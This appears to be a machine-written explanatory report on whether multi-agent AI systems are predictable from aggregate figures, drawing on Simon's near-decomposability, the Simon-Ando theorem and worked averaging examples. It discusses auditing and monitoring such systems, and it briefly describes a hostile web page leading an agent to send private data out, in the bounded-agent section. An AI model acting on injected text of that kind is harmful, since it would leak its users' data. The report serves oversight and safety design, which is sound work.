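# Whether near-decomposable systems of many AI agents stay predictable at the top

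## Near-decomposability and the question about AI agents

A system is nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly within groups and weakly between them. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, developed the idea in the early 1960s to explain why people can understand a firm, an economy or a large molecule without following each of its parts. If each group depends on the others only through totals and averages, an observer who knows those can leave out the rest.

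Systems of many AI agents now raise the same question. A company may run dozens of agents at once, and nobody reads everything they write to one another. An operator or outside auditor sees summary figures such as the number of finished tasks, the error rate and the bill. Those figures are enough to predict what the system will do next only if it has something like the property Simon described, or is predictable for some other reason.

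### Agents and systems of agents in 2026

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with instructions, memory and tools, so it can act over many steps. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) has a broader definition, "an AI system that interacts with an environment through observation and actions", and notes that a language model inside a product does not by itself make the product an agent. The distinction matters for prediction because an agent builds on its own earlier output, so its mistakes can compound, whereas a chatbot's mistake can end with one wrong answer.

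A multi-agent system consists of several agents that exchange messages or act on the same surroundings. In the most orderly arrangement, one agent, the orchestrator, splits a task among subagents. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a programming agent, describes subagents that report their results back to the conversation that started them. Each has its own context window, the text a model can take into account at one time, so the orchestrator receives a result without the steps behind it. *The Thin Orchestrator* (Rath, Jindal and Verma, 2026) reports that agents at Meta became more accurate and more efficient when engineers gave the orchestrating layer less to do. Even this arrangement isn't always a strict hierarchy, since Claude Code subagents that the main agent has named can also message each other, according to Anthropic.

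Other systems have a weak centre or none. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 45 agents that searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all had the same instructions. The agents coordinated on a shared forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which findings were new and valid.

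Agents with different owners can also meet in a market or a codebase. In *Project Deal*, Anthropic ran a classified-ad market for one week among employees of its San Francisco office, with AI agents representing both buyers and sellers. The links between agents in such settings arise from whatever both sides use, such as a price, a file or a server, rather than from a designer's plan. Anthropic judges that current agents work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool with defined inputs and outputs, but have trouble dealing with each other as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy.

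In this report, a team is a group of agents that interact more with each other than with other agents, which Simon's theory calls a "subsystem". Coupling is how much a change in one agent or team changes another, and ε is the strength of coupling between teams. An aggregate is a summary of a team or of the whole system, such as an average opinion, an error rate or total spending. The top level is the description of the whole system using aggregates, as an operator or auditor sees it.

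### Simon's building

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) imagines a building whose outer walls let no heat in or out. The walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and the partitions that divide each room into cubicles insulate poorly. At the start, temperatures vary widely between cubicles and between rooms. Several hours later, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, roughly the average of their starting temperatures, but one room may still be much warmer than the next. After several days, the temperature has evened out across the whole building.

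Simon drew two general propositions from cases like this. In the short run, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others. For the first few hours, the cubicles in a room settle much as they would if the other rooms did not exist. In the long run, each subsystem "depends in only an aggregate way on the behavior of the other components". Over the following days, a room warms or cools according to the average temperatures of its neighbours, and one thermometer per room is enough because it no longer matters which cubicles started out hot. In 1961, Simon and the economist Albert Ando proved a theorem that gives both propositions an exact form.

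A single thermometer is enough for a room only once the temperature has evened out across its cubicles. Before that, the reading depends on which cubicle it hangs in. Similarly, a team of agents must settle on something, such as a shared plan or a common answer, before much arrives from outside. A subagent that takes hundreds of steps and then returns one result meets this condition fairly well. A forum where every agent can read every post within seconds is a poor fit, because news from another team may reach an agent as fast as news from the agent's own team.

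The insulated outer wall also matters, because it keeps a change in the weather from warming every room at once. Agents that run on the same model have no equivalent insulation, so when the developer updates the model, the change reaches all the teams at once, however weak the coupling between them.

Simon wrote that very few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, and fewer still if ε has to be very small. Yet he found near-decomposability throughout nature and society, and he explained this partly by evolution. In his parable, two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make watches of about a thousand parts each. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the telephone, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts and loses only the one in hand. Simon estimated that if there is a one in a hundred chance of interruption each time a part is added, Tempus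 needs about four thousand times as long per watch as Hora. On this account, systems built from stable subassemblies are the ones that have had time to evolve. In *Near decomposability and the speed of evolution* (2002), Simon returned to this explanation and defined nearly decomposable systems as those whose parts interact at much higher rates within components than between them.

Simon had a further reason to expect near-decomposability in human organisations. A person can carry on only one conversation at a time, which limits how many people can take part in most kinds of exchange.

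Neither reason clearly applies to AI agents. Engineers can build a multi-agent system in days, without a long history of selection, and software can send a message to a thousand agents as easily as to one. Simon exempted mass communication from the limit on conversation. He also left open the possibility that complex systems without a hierarchy "may to a considerable extent escape our observation and our understanding". If so, the fact that many of the systems people already understand are nearly decomposable is weak evidence about a new kind of system.

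### Three properties that are easy to confuse

Levin's *The Architect of Complexity* lists four of the ideas that Simon's essay combines: complexity, hierarchy, modularity and near-decomposability. For AI agents, it helps to distinguish three properties.

Structural modularity means that the diagram of who communicates with whom has few or thin links between teams. An auditor can often check this from configuration files. Near-decomposability means that coupling is strong within teams and weak but non-zero between them, and establishing it requires knowing what effects the messages have. (With no coupling between teams, the system is simply decomposable, like a gas so thin that its molecules hardly affect each other.) Aggregability means that the current aggregates alone are enough to predict the next ones.

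A system can have a modular diagram without being nearly decomposable. Suppose a single channel joins two teams of twenty agents, and the only message ever sent along it is an order to stop work because the tests are broken. The teams have only one link and rarely use it, but that one message halts all twenty agents on the receiving team. Conversely, if every agent can read a common forum but acts only on posts from its own team, the diagram is dense but the coupling between teams is weak.

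Simon's own wording makes this confusion easy. For heat, he measured a link by how much heat flows across it per degree of temperature difference. For social groups, he suggested measuring how often the members interact. Frequency is a fair measure of influence when most messages matter about equally, but not when a single message can reverse a decision. Yang (2025), in *Near decomposability of complex networks based on Simon's theory of complexity architecture*, therefore requires a weighted network, which records how strong each interaction is as well as whether it exists. Yang also treats near-decomposability of structure and of behaviour as needing to be shown separately. Watson and Pollack, in *Modular Interdependency in Complex Dynamical Systems*, go further and question the intuition that modules must be approximately independent.

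A system can be aggregable without being nearly decomposable. Simon's building is insulated from the outside, so its total heat doesn't change from one day to the next. We can therefore predict tomorrow's total exactly from today's, however the rooms are arranged and whether the inner walls are thick, thin or absent.

Weak coupling also does not guarantee that the auditor sees the right aggregate. Suppose two teams of agents each report an average confidence of one half that a database is safe to delete. Every agent in the first team is undecided. In the second team, half the agents are certain that deletion is safe, half are certain that it is not, and any agent may act alone. Only the second team deletes the database. An auditor who also saw the spread of confidence could tell the teams apart.

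### The hopeful argument

The case for expecting large systems of agents to be predictable from above has four premises:

1. Dividing a large AI system into subsystems keeps the links between them weak.
2. Weak links give Simon's two propositions: approximate independence in the short run, and dependence only through aggregates in the long run.
3. People can measure those aggregates and model how they change.
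4. Those aggregates include what matters for safety.

If all four hold, an operator can predict the behaviour that matters without reading the agents' messages. If one fails, the conclusion may still be true, but it needs a different argument.

*Artificial Organisations* (2026) applies the first half of this reasoning to groups of language-model agents, extending Simon's account of why organisations function despite imperfect communication. On this view, a limited context window constrains an agent much as limited attention and memory constrain a human employee, so the way to make the group reliable is through organisational structure rather than the training of individual agents. The analogy is partly right, because an agent that can take in only so much text has to work from summaries of what others did. But the claim about weak links depends on a limit to how far one sentence can change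 what an agent does next, and a context window sets no such limit.

Simon's essay supports one step of the hopeful argument better than the other. A theorem shows that weak links lead to the two propositions under stated conditions. The essay offers only examples, from physics, biology, economics and human organisations, for the claim that division goes together with weak links. Simon qualified the economic example by noting that the consumption side of an economy has strong links to most other sectors and needs special treatment. An orchestrator, a shared repository or a common forum may hold the same position in a multi-agent system.

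The premises about measurement and safety have no real counterpart in the essay, because they hold automatically in its heat example. Temperature is what the thermometer measures, what drives the flow of heat, and what one wants to know. An auditor of AI agents has no single quantity that fills all three roles. Total spending is easy to measure but may have little influence on what the agents do next, and some of the events that matter most for safety, such as one agent publishing a password, barely change any average.

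### What "predictable at the top" can mean

Calling a system predictable can mean three things. The weakest is that we can forecast its usual outcome, such as next week's error rate or the bill for a typical month. Past records can support such a forecast as long as conditions stay much the same. A more demanding meaning is that we can forecast when the outcome will change abruptly, for instance at what number of agents, or at what share of faulty messages, a system that normally corrects its errors starts to spread them. Records from ordinary weeks may show no sign of such a tipping point, where a small further change moves the whole system to a different state. The third meaning is that we can bound the worst case, so that losses never exceed some limit, even in rare states and those an attacker might bring about.

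In Simon's building, all three hold. The room averages drift smoothly towards each other, nothing changes suddenly, and no cubicle ever becomes hotter than the hottest one was at the start. If one cubicle contains a wastepaper basket, some of the three can hold without the others. The room's average temperature is still a good predictor on nearly every day. But paper catches fire above a certain temperature, and how close the hottest cubicle is to that temperature cannot be determined from the room's average. Once a fire starts, the old upper limit no longer holds.

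A multi-agent system can likewise be predictable in one sense but not another. A finance department budgeting for its agents needs to know the usual outcome. To determine whether the same agents could disable a payment system, a regulator needs a bound on the possible outcomes, which a year of accurate budgets does not provide.

The wastepaper basket is an example of nonlinearity, which means that effects are out of proportion to their causes. Heat flow in the building is linear, so doubling the temperature difference doubles the flow. Agents often respond nonlinearly, since a slightly stronger argument may change nothing or may reverse a decision. *Simon on complexity* (2013), a post on the blog Understanding Society, notes that the 1962 essay does not contain the idea of nonlinear causes, and that such causes make it hard to separate the influences of connected subsystems. Simon later added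 a chapter on other approaches to complexity to the 1996 edition of his book *The Sciences of the Artificial*. In it he discussed chaotic systems, which follow fixed rules but can change course radically after a tiny disturbance. He did not withdraw the earlier theory, and the two propositions appear unchanged in the next chapter.

The two positions are at least partly compatible. Chaos rules out long forecasts of a system's exact path, but its averages can remain predictable, which is why the climate decades from now is easier to forecast than the weather on a given day that far ahead. If other teams respond only to a chaotic team's averages, aggregates may still be enough to predict the top level, but if they respond to its next decision, a tiny disturbance in that team can spread to the top.

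*A contraction based, singular perturbation approach to near-decomposability in complex systems* (Bousquet and Slotine, 2015) reformulates Simon's idea for nonlinear systems using a property called contraction. A subsystem contracts if its paths from different starting points converge, so the effect of where it started gradually fades. Some teams of agents may behave this way, for example when repeated checking against the same test suite leads them to the same program from any first draft. But if a team writes an early mistake into its shared memory and rereads that memory at every step, the mistake may never stop affecting its work.

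## How weak links separate fast behaviour from slow behaviour

Simon's two propositions rest on a theorem about systems whose state at time t is a list of numbers, x(t). Each number at the next step is a weighted sum of the current ones, so x(t+1) = A x(t), where A is a fixed table of weights. Ando and Simon (1961) used this equation to study economies in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*. Meyer and Wessell (2010), in *Stochastic Data Clustering*, picture three small countries whose companies exchange a lot of capital at home and a little across borders. The same equation describes DeGroot learning, in which agents revise an opinion by averaging it with the opinions they hear.

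The theorem applies when we can write A as A* + εC. The table A* holds only the links within teams, so it has one block of weights per team and zeros everywhere else. C holds the links between teams, and ε scales their strength.

### Four agents in two teams

Suppose agents 1 and 2 form one team and agents 3 and 4 form another. Each agent holds a number between 0 and 1, its confidence that a patch fixes a bug. In every round, each agent replaces its number with a weighted average in which its own number has weight 0.59, its partner's has 0.4, and that of each member of the other team has 0.005. In the notation above, A* has weights of 0.6 and 0.4 inside each team. With ε = 0.01, εC takes 0.01 from the weight each agent gives itself and splits it equally between the two agents on the other team.

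If the agents start at 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, their confidence develops as follows:

| Rounds completed | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.733 | 0.657 | 0.224 | 0.186 |
| 3 | 0.687 | 0.684 | 0.215 | 0.214 |
| 34 | 0.576 | 0.576 | 0.324 | 0.324 |
| 200 | 0.454 | 0.454 | 0.446 | 0.446 |

Within three rounds, partners almost agree, but the gap between the two team averages shrinks only from 0.50 to 0.47. That gap takes about 34 rounds to halve.

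### Eigenvalues as rates of fading

The two speeds come from patterns of disagreement that keep their shape while they shrink. The difference between agents 1 and 2 is one such pattern. Both agents give the outsiders the same weight, so the outsiders' numbers cancel when we subtract one agent's number from the other's. Each agent puts 0.59 on its own number and 0.4 on its partner's, so each round multiplies their difference by 0.59 − 0.4 = 0.19. A disagreement of 0.4 falls to 0.076 after one round.

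The gap between the teams fades much more slowly. Each team's new average is 0.99 of its old average plus 0.01 of the other team's, so the gap is multiplied by 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 each round. If all four agents agree, nothing changes, because the weights in each row add up to one, so full agreement has a factor of exactly 1.

Such a pattern is called an eigenvector of A, and its factor is the eigenvalue. Any starting position of the four agents is a mixture of four patterns: a common level, a gap between the teams, and one disagreement inside each team. Each pattern fades independently at its own rate. After t rounds, a pattern with factor λ has shrunk to λ^t of its original size, so its half-life is ln 0.5 / ln λ. This is about 0.4 rounds for a factor of 0.19 and about 34 rounds for 0.98.

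If we remove the links between the teams, the four factors become 1, 1, 0.2 and 0.2. Two of them are 1 because each team now keeps its own average for ever. Restoring the weak links lowers one of these to 0.98 and hardly affects the other factors. The same pattern holds for larger systems that average in this way. With ten teams, ten factors lie at or near 1, and if each team settles quickly, the others lie well below, leaving a gap that separates slow behaviour from fast behaviour.

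### The theorem and its stages

Ando and Simon proved that a nearly decomposable system behaves like a combination of two simpler systems, a set of teams that each run as if alone and an aggregate system with a single variable for each team. The proof first shows that the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of A approach those of A* as ε shrinks, then compares the sizes of the fading patterns at different times.

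Shpak, Stadler and colleagues, in *Simon-Ando Decomposability and Fitness Landscapes*, restate the result as four stages and apply it to evolving populations. Where one stage ends and the next begins depends on how large an error we are willing to neglect. In the four-agent example, with a tolerance of 10%, the stages are roughly these:

- Until round 2, partners are still settling their differences.
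- From round 2 to round 5, each team has settled, and the gap between the teams is still within 10% of its starting value.
- From round 5 to round 114, the teams drift together as units.
- After round 114, less than a tenth of the original gap is left, and the whole system is close to a common value.

Shpak and colleagues stress that decomposability and aggregability hold over different periods. While the teams are settling, a system like this is decomposable because we can predict each team while ignoring the other, but it is generally not aggregable. During the slow drift it is aggregable, but each team's future now depends on the other's average, so the system is no longer decomposable. Both properties hold only in the period between, which is long only if the teams settle much faster than they influence each other.

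*Proof of the Simon-Ando Theorem* (Hartfiel, 1996) shows the same stages in another way. Multiplying A by itself k times produces a table of how much each agent's starting number counts towards each agent's number after k rounds. In the example, agent 1's confidence after three rounds consists of 49% of its own starting number, 48% of its partner's and about 1.5% of each outsider's. The table's rows for agents 1 and 2 are almost identical. In the very long run, all four rows are the same, and each starting number counts for 25%.

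The theorem gives no threshold for how small ε must be. Fisher and Ando (1962), in *Two Theorems on Ceteris Paribus in the Analysis of Dynamic Systems*, explain that "sufficiently weak" depends on the accuracy required. For any standard of accuracy short of perfection, some non-zero coupling is weak enough, but a stricter standard requires weaker links. An auditor who calls a system of agents nearly decomposable must therefore also say how large an error is acceptable and over what period. Meyer and Wessell likewise give no cut-off for their measure of coupling, the share of all weight that lies between groups. They treat it as a relative number, useful for comparing different ways of dividing a system.

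Fisher and Ando also discuss a companion theorem for systems in which one group strongly influences another but is only weakly influenced in return. In such systems too, the variables within each group come to move in proportion to each other, so a single index can represent the group. Subagents that take detailed orders from an orchestrator and return one short result roughly fit this description.

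Meyer and Wessell use the theorem in reverse. They let the system run and group the numbers that stay close together, rather than starting from known groups and predicting how they behave. Applied to agents, this method would identify teams from their behaviour, and those teams might differ from the ones on the organisation chart.

### Averages that follow an exact law

In the four-agent example, the team averages are easier to predict than the theorem promises. Call them a and b. In every round,

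new a = 0.99 a + 0.01 b, and new b = 0.01 a + 0.99 b.

This law is exact from the start, even before partners agree. The team averages begin at 0.7 and 0.2, and the law gives 0.695 for the first team after one round. In the table, agents 1 and 2 are at 0.733 and 0.657 after that round, which also average to 0.695.

The law can be exact even when the links between the teams are strong. If each agent gives a weight of 0.1 to itself, 0.1 to its partner and 0.4 to each outsider, then each team gives the other four times as much weight as itself, so the system is far from nearly decomposable. The averages still follow an exact law, in which the new a is 0.2 a + 0.8 b and the new b is 0.8 a + 0.2 b. Averages of 0.7 and 0.2 become 0.3 and 0.6. The gap between them changes sign in each round and shrinks to 60% of its size, and we can predict all of this from the two averages alone.

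The law is exact because of symmetry. The two members of a team have equal total influence on their own team, and equal total influence on the other team. If they swapped numbers, neither team's next average would change. Weak links are neither necessary nor sufficient for this symmetry.

Such symmetry is rare outside worked examples. *Aggregation and Decomposition in Population Projection* (Rogers, 1976) considers a demographer who has to forecast the population of 265 US metropolitan areas and wants to merge some of them. Rogers judged the conditions for merging without error to be so strict that they are almost never met in practice. The conditions are still a useful guide to what to merge. For example, if two variables always move together, a single variable can replace both without error.

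Teams of identical agents with identical instructions may be more symmetric than cities are. But team members often have different roles, and an agent that reports to the rest of the system has more influence outside the team than one that only runs tests.

### One uneven link

Suppose we change the example so that only agents 1 and 3 listen to each other across the teams. Each gives the other a weight of 0.02, keeps 0.58 for itself and gives 0.4 to its partner. Agents 2 and 4 each keep 0.6 and give 0.4 to their partners. The total weight between the teams is the same as before. Meyer and Wessell's measure of coupling is 1% in both versions, so it can't distinguish them.

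If we assume that partners agree, the law for the averages is also the same as before, and it predicts that the gap between the teams is multiplied by 0.98 each round. The actual slow factor is 0.9805. The gap therefore closes by 1.95% per round rather than 2%, so the drift is about 2.5% slower than predicted, and the half-life is 35.2 rounds rather than 34.3.

The error arises because partners' values still differ slightly while the drift continues. Agent 1 receives input from the other team directly, while agent 2 receives it only through agent 1, so agent 1's value is always slightly closer to the other team's than agent 2's is. The same is true of agent 3 and its partner. The difference between agents 1 and 3, which drives the drift, is therefore only 97.5% of the difference between the team averages.

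The averages can also miss a change altogether. Suppose that agents 1 and 4 start at 0 and agents 2 and 3 start at 1. Both teams then have an average of 0.5, so any law that uses only the averages must treat them alike. Yet after three rounds the averages are about 0.512 and 0.488. They move apart because the first team hears only from agent 3, the second team's confident member, while the second team hears only from the first team's doubtful member.

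In this example the relative error in the speed of drift is roughly c/(2p), where c is the weight of the link between the teams and p is the weight that partners give each other. If we double c to 0.04, the error doubles to about 5%. If we instead leave c at 0.02 and cut p from 0.4 to 0.04, the drift becomes about 24% slower than the law predicts. Partners then take more than seven rounds to halve a disagreement, up from less than half a round, so new differences between them build up faster than they can settle.

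*Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems* (Courtois, 1975) shows that, for systems in general, the accuracy of the Simon-Ando approximation depends on the maximum coupling ε between the groups and on each group's indecomposability and conditioning. Indecomposability is how far a group is from splitting into smaller groups that barely influence each other. A group that is close to splitting settles slowly, like the partners with p = 0.04. Conditioning is how sensitive a group's own patterns are to small changes in its weights. Courtois also derived a way to compute estimates of order ε² from the properties of the groups. In the four-agent example, the error in the slow factor itself is of this order, since doubling c roughly quadruples it. Courtois and Louchard (1976) extended the analysis to the accuracy of all the eigenvalues and eigenvectors.

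To apply Courtois's result, an auditor needs to measure both the traffic between teams and how quickly each team resolves its internal disagreements. A team whose members argue for weeks may need to count as two teams.

How one constructs the law for the averages also matters. Shpak and colleagues compared the Simon-Ando law, which assumes that each team has settled, with a law that minimises the squared error over all times. In their numerical results, each law gave reasonable forecasts in some cases where the other failed. The Simon-Ando law did well where fast and slow behaviour were clearly separate.

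### How tight the error bounds are

Most of the recent work that guarantees a limit on the error, rather than describing roughly what the error depends on, concerns Markov chains. In a Markov chain, a system jumps at random between states, and the probability of each jump depends only on the current state. The mathematics is closely related to that of the four agents. If we treat the weight agent 1 gives agent 3 as the probability that a token jumps from 1 to 3, and do the same for the other weights, then agent 1's opinion after k rounds is an average of the agents' starting opinions. Each opinion is weighted by the probability that a token starting at agent 1 is at that agent after k jumps.

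Michel and Siegle (2024), in *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains*, bound the error from replacing a Markov chain with a smaller model. They compare the result of taking one step in the small model and then expanding to the full set of states with the result of expanding first and then taking one step in the full chain. If the two results match from every starting point, the small model's dynamics are exact. Otherwise, provided that the small model is itself a Markov chain, each step adds at most the largest difference between the two results, so the total error after k steps is at most the initial error plus k times that difference.

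This bound is tight for the first step: for suitable small models, there is always a starting position that produces exactly the error it allows. Over longer periods it can be very loose. In the example with one uneven link, it allows the error in the forecast of a team's average to grow by 0.01 each round. After 100 rounds the allowed error is 1, the entire scale of confidence, so the bound no longer rules anything out. The actual error never exceeds about 0.012, whatever the agents' starting numbers. It peaks in round 3 and then shrinks because the averaging that makes partners agree also reduces earlier errors, an effect the bound doesn't include.

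Michel and Siegle also show that the one-step difference does not limit the error in where the system settles. In one of their three-state examples, the final error is 0.351, larger than the one-step difference of 0.344. A forecaster who has checked a small model step by step therefore needs a separate argument about its long-run predictions.

Weak coupling alone is not enough to improve the general bound. *Finding the Smallest Possible Exact Aggregation of a Markov Chain* (Sonnentag, 2025), a bachelor's thesis, gives an example of a nearly decomposable chain with three states for which the error equals a version of the general bound at every step. The example is rather artificial, because the small model has a single variable although the chain has two groups, and the error comes from a jump inside one group rather than from the weak link. A better bound needs further conditions, and Courtois's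 analysis suggests that fast settling inside the groups is a good candidate.

In *Harmonic-Mean Aggregation of Continuous-Time Markov Chains with Reachability Error Bounds*, Hu, Taylor and Zhang (2026) study the probability that a system reaches a given state before a deadline, which is closer to what a safety auditor wants to know than an average is. For each group of states, they track the mean error and the spread of errors within the group. Their bounds hold for every deadline, and computing them doesn't require solving the full model. They also proved all their results in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof.

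The average was wrong for the uneven link because partners differed, and tracking the spread addresses that weakness. Hu and colleagues also show that it matters which quantity is averaged. In their running example, a system leaves one state at a rate of 2 per unit of time and another at a rate of 8. The average rate is 5, which implies a mean wait of 0.2. But the actual waits, 1/2 and 1/8, average 0.3125, so a model built on the average rate runs too fast. Similarly, if half of a company's agents finish a task in ten minutes and half in an hour, their average speed is a poor guide to how long a typical task takes.

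### What the theorem assumes about agents

The theorem assumes fixed weights, linear updates and teams that settle faster than they influence each other. It also assumes that nothing enters the system from outside, as in Simon's insulated building.

The equation uses only the current state, but it can still describe agents that act on what they read many rounds ago. Fisher and Ando point out that one can always redefine the state to include past values. An agent that remembers its last five opinions is then represented by five numbers instead of one. This makes the system larger, and it may settle more slowly because an old opinion can keep returning.

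A harder problem is that an agent's state is text. Two agents with a confidence of 0.7 may have different reasons for it and respond differently to the same message. Replacing each agent's text with a number is already a form of aggregation, and we need experiments to find out whether it works because that can't be derived from the theorem.

Some of those experiments are encouraging. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) is one of several studies that fit classical opinion models to conversations between language models. Its DeepSeek V3 agents followed DeGroot's linear averaging model closely. Qwen2.5 agents fitted next best, and Mistral Large agents fitted worst, possibly because a different mechanism governs their opinions. These language models are no longer recent, and a conversation about opinions is simpler than a software project.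 Still, the results show that linear averaging can describe some language-model agents well, depending on the model they use.

Many agents also hold on to their first opinion. The Friedkin-Johnsen model adds this stubbornness to DeGroot averaging by pulling each agent back towards its starting point, and the updates stay linear. Suppose each agent in the original, symmetric example gives its starting number a weight of 0.1 and scales down its other weights to make room. About 12% of the original disagreement between partners then remains permanently, as does about 85% of the gap between the teams. The law for the averages is still exact, but it needs each team's starting average as well as its current one, and an auditor who arrives late won't have the starting averages.

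*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports a more serious departure, in which agents from some model families end up outside the group's initial range of opinions. For example, a group that started between 0.3 and 0.6 might settle on 0.8. Neither DeGroot averaging nor the Friedkin-Johnsen model can produce this, because an average always lies within the range of the numbers averaged. A pull towards some fixed value that the model itself brings to the discussion could produce it. The updates might then still be linear, but nobody could forecast the outcome from the agents' opinions alone.

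Errors in communication can have a similar effect. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) measured how models distort opinions when passing them on. GPT models exaggerated opinions in both directions, Llama shifted them all downwards, and Claude amplified negative ones. When agents simply averaged the opinions they heard, asymmetric distortions accumulated until the agents confidently agreed on the wrong value.

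Small distortions can build up because the eigenvalue of 1 means that the averaging rule does not reverse a shift in the common level, even as disagreements fade. Suppose each of the four agents hears every other agent's number as 0.02 too low. The overall average then falls by about 0.008 per round. By the time the gap between the teams has halved, the average has dropped by 0.28, from 0.45 to 0.17. With the stubbornness described above, the total drop is only about 0.07. This agrees with the finding in *Bayesian Belief Layer* that agents anchored to their initial opinions stay much closer to the correct value. Stubbornness can therefore make the top level more reliable, even though it prevents agreement.

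The assumption of fixed weights fails if agents listen more to those who already agree with them. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) includes models with this tendency, called homophily, among those it considers for groups of language models. With homophily, the weights depend on the opinions, so no single table A describes the system, and the fading factors change as the opinions do. In an extreme case, the four agents might, after round 3, ignore any number more than 0.3 away from their own. The teams stand at about 0.69 and 0.21, so they would stop influencing each other and the slow drift would stop. If outside news then moved one team to within 0.3 of the other, the drift would start again. A forecast based on the first few rounds would be wrong in both cases.

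*Characterizing Opinion Evolution* also warns that weights fitted to one network mix the agents' own tendencies with the structure of that network. An operator who measures A for one arrangement of teams can't assume the same numbers apply after a reorganisation. Mean-field theory addresses the separate question of whether one can predict a group's behaviour from tests of single agents.

Agents doing real work are more likely to break the theorem's linearity assumption than any other. *Decomposability, Near Decomposability, and Balanced Price Change under Constant Returns to Scale* (Fisher, 1963) extends only the theorem's long-run results, and only to a narrow class of nonlinear systems. These systems describe prices in an economy with constant returns to scale, where doubling all inputs doubles the output. The class doesn't include an agent that deletes a file once its confidence passes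 0.9.

Shpak and colleagues found a comparable limit in biology. A wide range of evolving populations satisfy the Simon-Ando conditions when only point mutations occur, and at a low enough rate. The conditions seem hard to satisfy with genetic recombination, which combines material from two parents. Agents that merge drafts from different teams may cause the same difficulty, since the value of a merged draft can depend on how its parts fit together rather than on the quality of each part.

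The assumption about speed is easier to check. An operator can record how long a team takes to settle on a plan and how long a change in one team takes to show up in another. If the first time is much shorter, as in the symmetric example, the ratio also indicates how often an auditor needs to look. But the ratio holds only while the links stay as weak as they were during the measurement.

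## Whether dividing work among AI agents keeps their links weak

The first premise of the hopeful argument is that dividing work among AI agents keeps the links between them weak. The Simon-Ando theorem assumes weak links, so it can't support this premise. Designers argued for the premise before language-model agents existed. The relevant experiments are more recent, and few measured coupling directly.

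### Services with narrow boundaries

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed viewing general intelligence as many AI services that each perform a task, such as translation, whereas studies of superintelligence have typically imagined a single mind that pursues its own goals. In this model, some services develop new ones under human guidance. Agents are one type of product among many, and progress does not depend on them.

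Drexler argued that restricting the information and resources that cross a service's boundary limits what the service can do, even if its algorithm is opaque. If a translation service only receives one document and returns another, a different team's plans can affect it only through the document it receives. Drexler also expected services to compete with and check each other. But he left the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour to further study, so he did not treat division as sufficient.

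In Drexler's account, structure comes from putting components together rather than from partitioning a single system. But in many multi-agent systems of 2026, a developer gives several copies of one general model different instructions. The copy that runs the tests could also write code or search the web, so the developer has to set limits to keep its role narrow.

*Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues) recommends setting such limits deliberately. In a bounded multi-agent system, designers restrict what each agent can observe, infer and do, using permissions, audit trails, records of where information came from, and typed interfaces, which fix the form of what an agent accepts and returns. For example, a company should not give one agent private data, untrusted web pages and free communication with the outside world all at once, because text on a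 hostile page could lead the agent to send the private data to a stranger.

A typed interface might weaken the coupling between agents. If the agent that reads web pages may return only a price and a date, a hostile page can make it report a false price but can't use it to pass on an instruction, as it could with a free-text report. The interface limits how many different effects one agent can have on another, but not how large each effect is. If the receiving agent places an order whenever the price falls below 100, one false price is enough to trigger an order.

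Hyland and colleagues argue that boundaries also make a system easier to verify, since an assessor can check components, interfaces and protocols separately instead of an opaque whole. This works only if the components' specifications cover all the ways they affect each other. Hyland and colleagues accept that an orchestrator with unrestricted access would bring back the single powerful system they want to avoid, so they would bound orchestrators too. They also accept that bounded agents can produce dynamics that are harder to predict than one model's behaviour, but reply that people can read messages and logs more easily than a model's internal activations. Readable messages help an investigator trace a failure, but Simon's scheme was attractive because nobody would need to read them.

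Hyland and colleagues argue mainly from analogies with cells, firms and markets, and from other researchers' experiments. They present their case as a research agenda, and one of its questions is when bounded modular systems are the better choice.

### A document system with enforced boundaries

*Artificial Organisations* applies Simon's theory directly and describes a working system in which an agent called the Composer drafts a document. The Corroborator compares the draft with the source material, and the Critic judges the strength of the draft's argument without seeing the sources. The Critic has no tool for retrieving source documents, so this restriction does not depend on it following instructions.

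The Critic sees only the draft and the assignment because a reviewer who knows that good evidence exists may accept a claim that the text fails to support. The sources cannot sway the Critic, so the two checkers should make different mistakes. Other links stay strong, because a check that could not change the draft would be useless. The Composer receives all the comments from both checkers and keeps revising until the Corroborator finds every claim supported and the Critic's score reaches 85 out of 100. In Simon's terms, the three agents therefore form one tightly coupled team with one link removed, rather than several weakly coupled teams.

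The system ran 474 tasks. The Corroborator checked 733 documents and labelled 52% of them fabricated, meaning at least one claim lacked support. In the 98 projects with complete review cycles, the Critic's score rose by 25 points on average, a mean relative gain of 79%. One task was to write a literature review from only a list of search results. After two rejected drafts and a third that scored 28, the Composer refused to invent themes and offered four alternatives, which scored 85.

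*Artificial Organisations* treats the nearly even split between accepted and rejected documents as a sign of genuine quality control, but a checker that tossed a coin would also reject about half. The label "fabricated" also covers true statements that the sources fail to document, which is one reason the Corroborator rejected six consecutive drafts about the system's own features. The rising scores come from the Critic whose comments the Composer was trying to satisfy. The paper doesn't compare the system with a single agent, or with a Critic that could read the sources, though it lists such comparisons as future work. It does establish that a developer can enforce a boundary between agents in software, where a human organisation would have to rely on rules and trust.

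### A search in which agents hardly needed each other

Anthropic searched code for security flaws both with 45 agents that shared a forum and with separate agents that had no contact and were assigned different sections of the code. Using Claude Mythos Preview, the agents sharing a forum used 27 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) and found 266 flaws. The separate agents used 6.5 million tokens and found 21.

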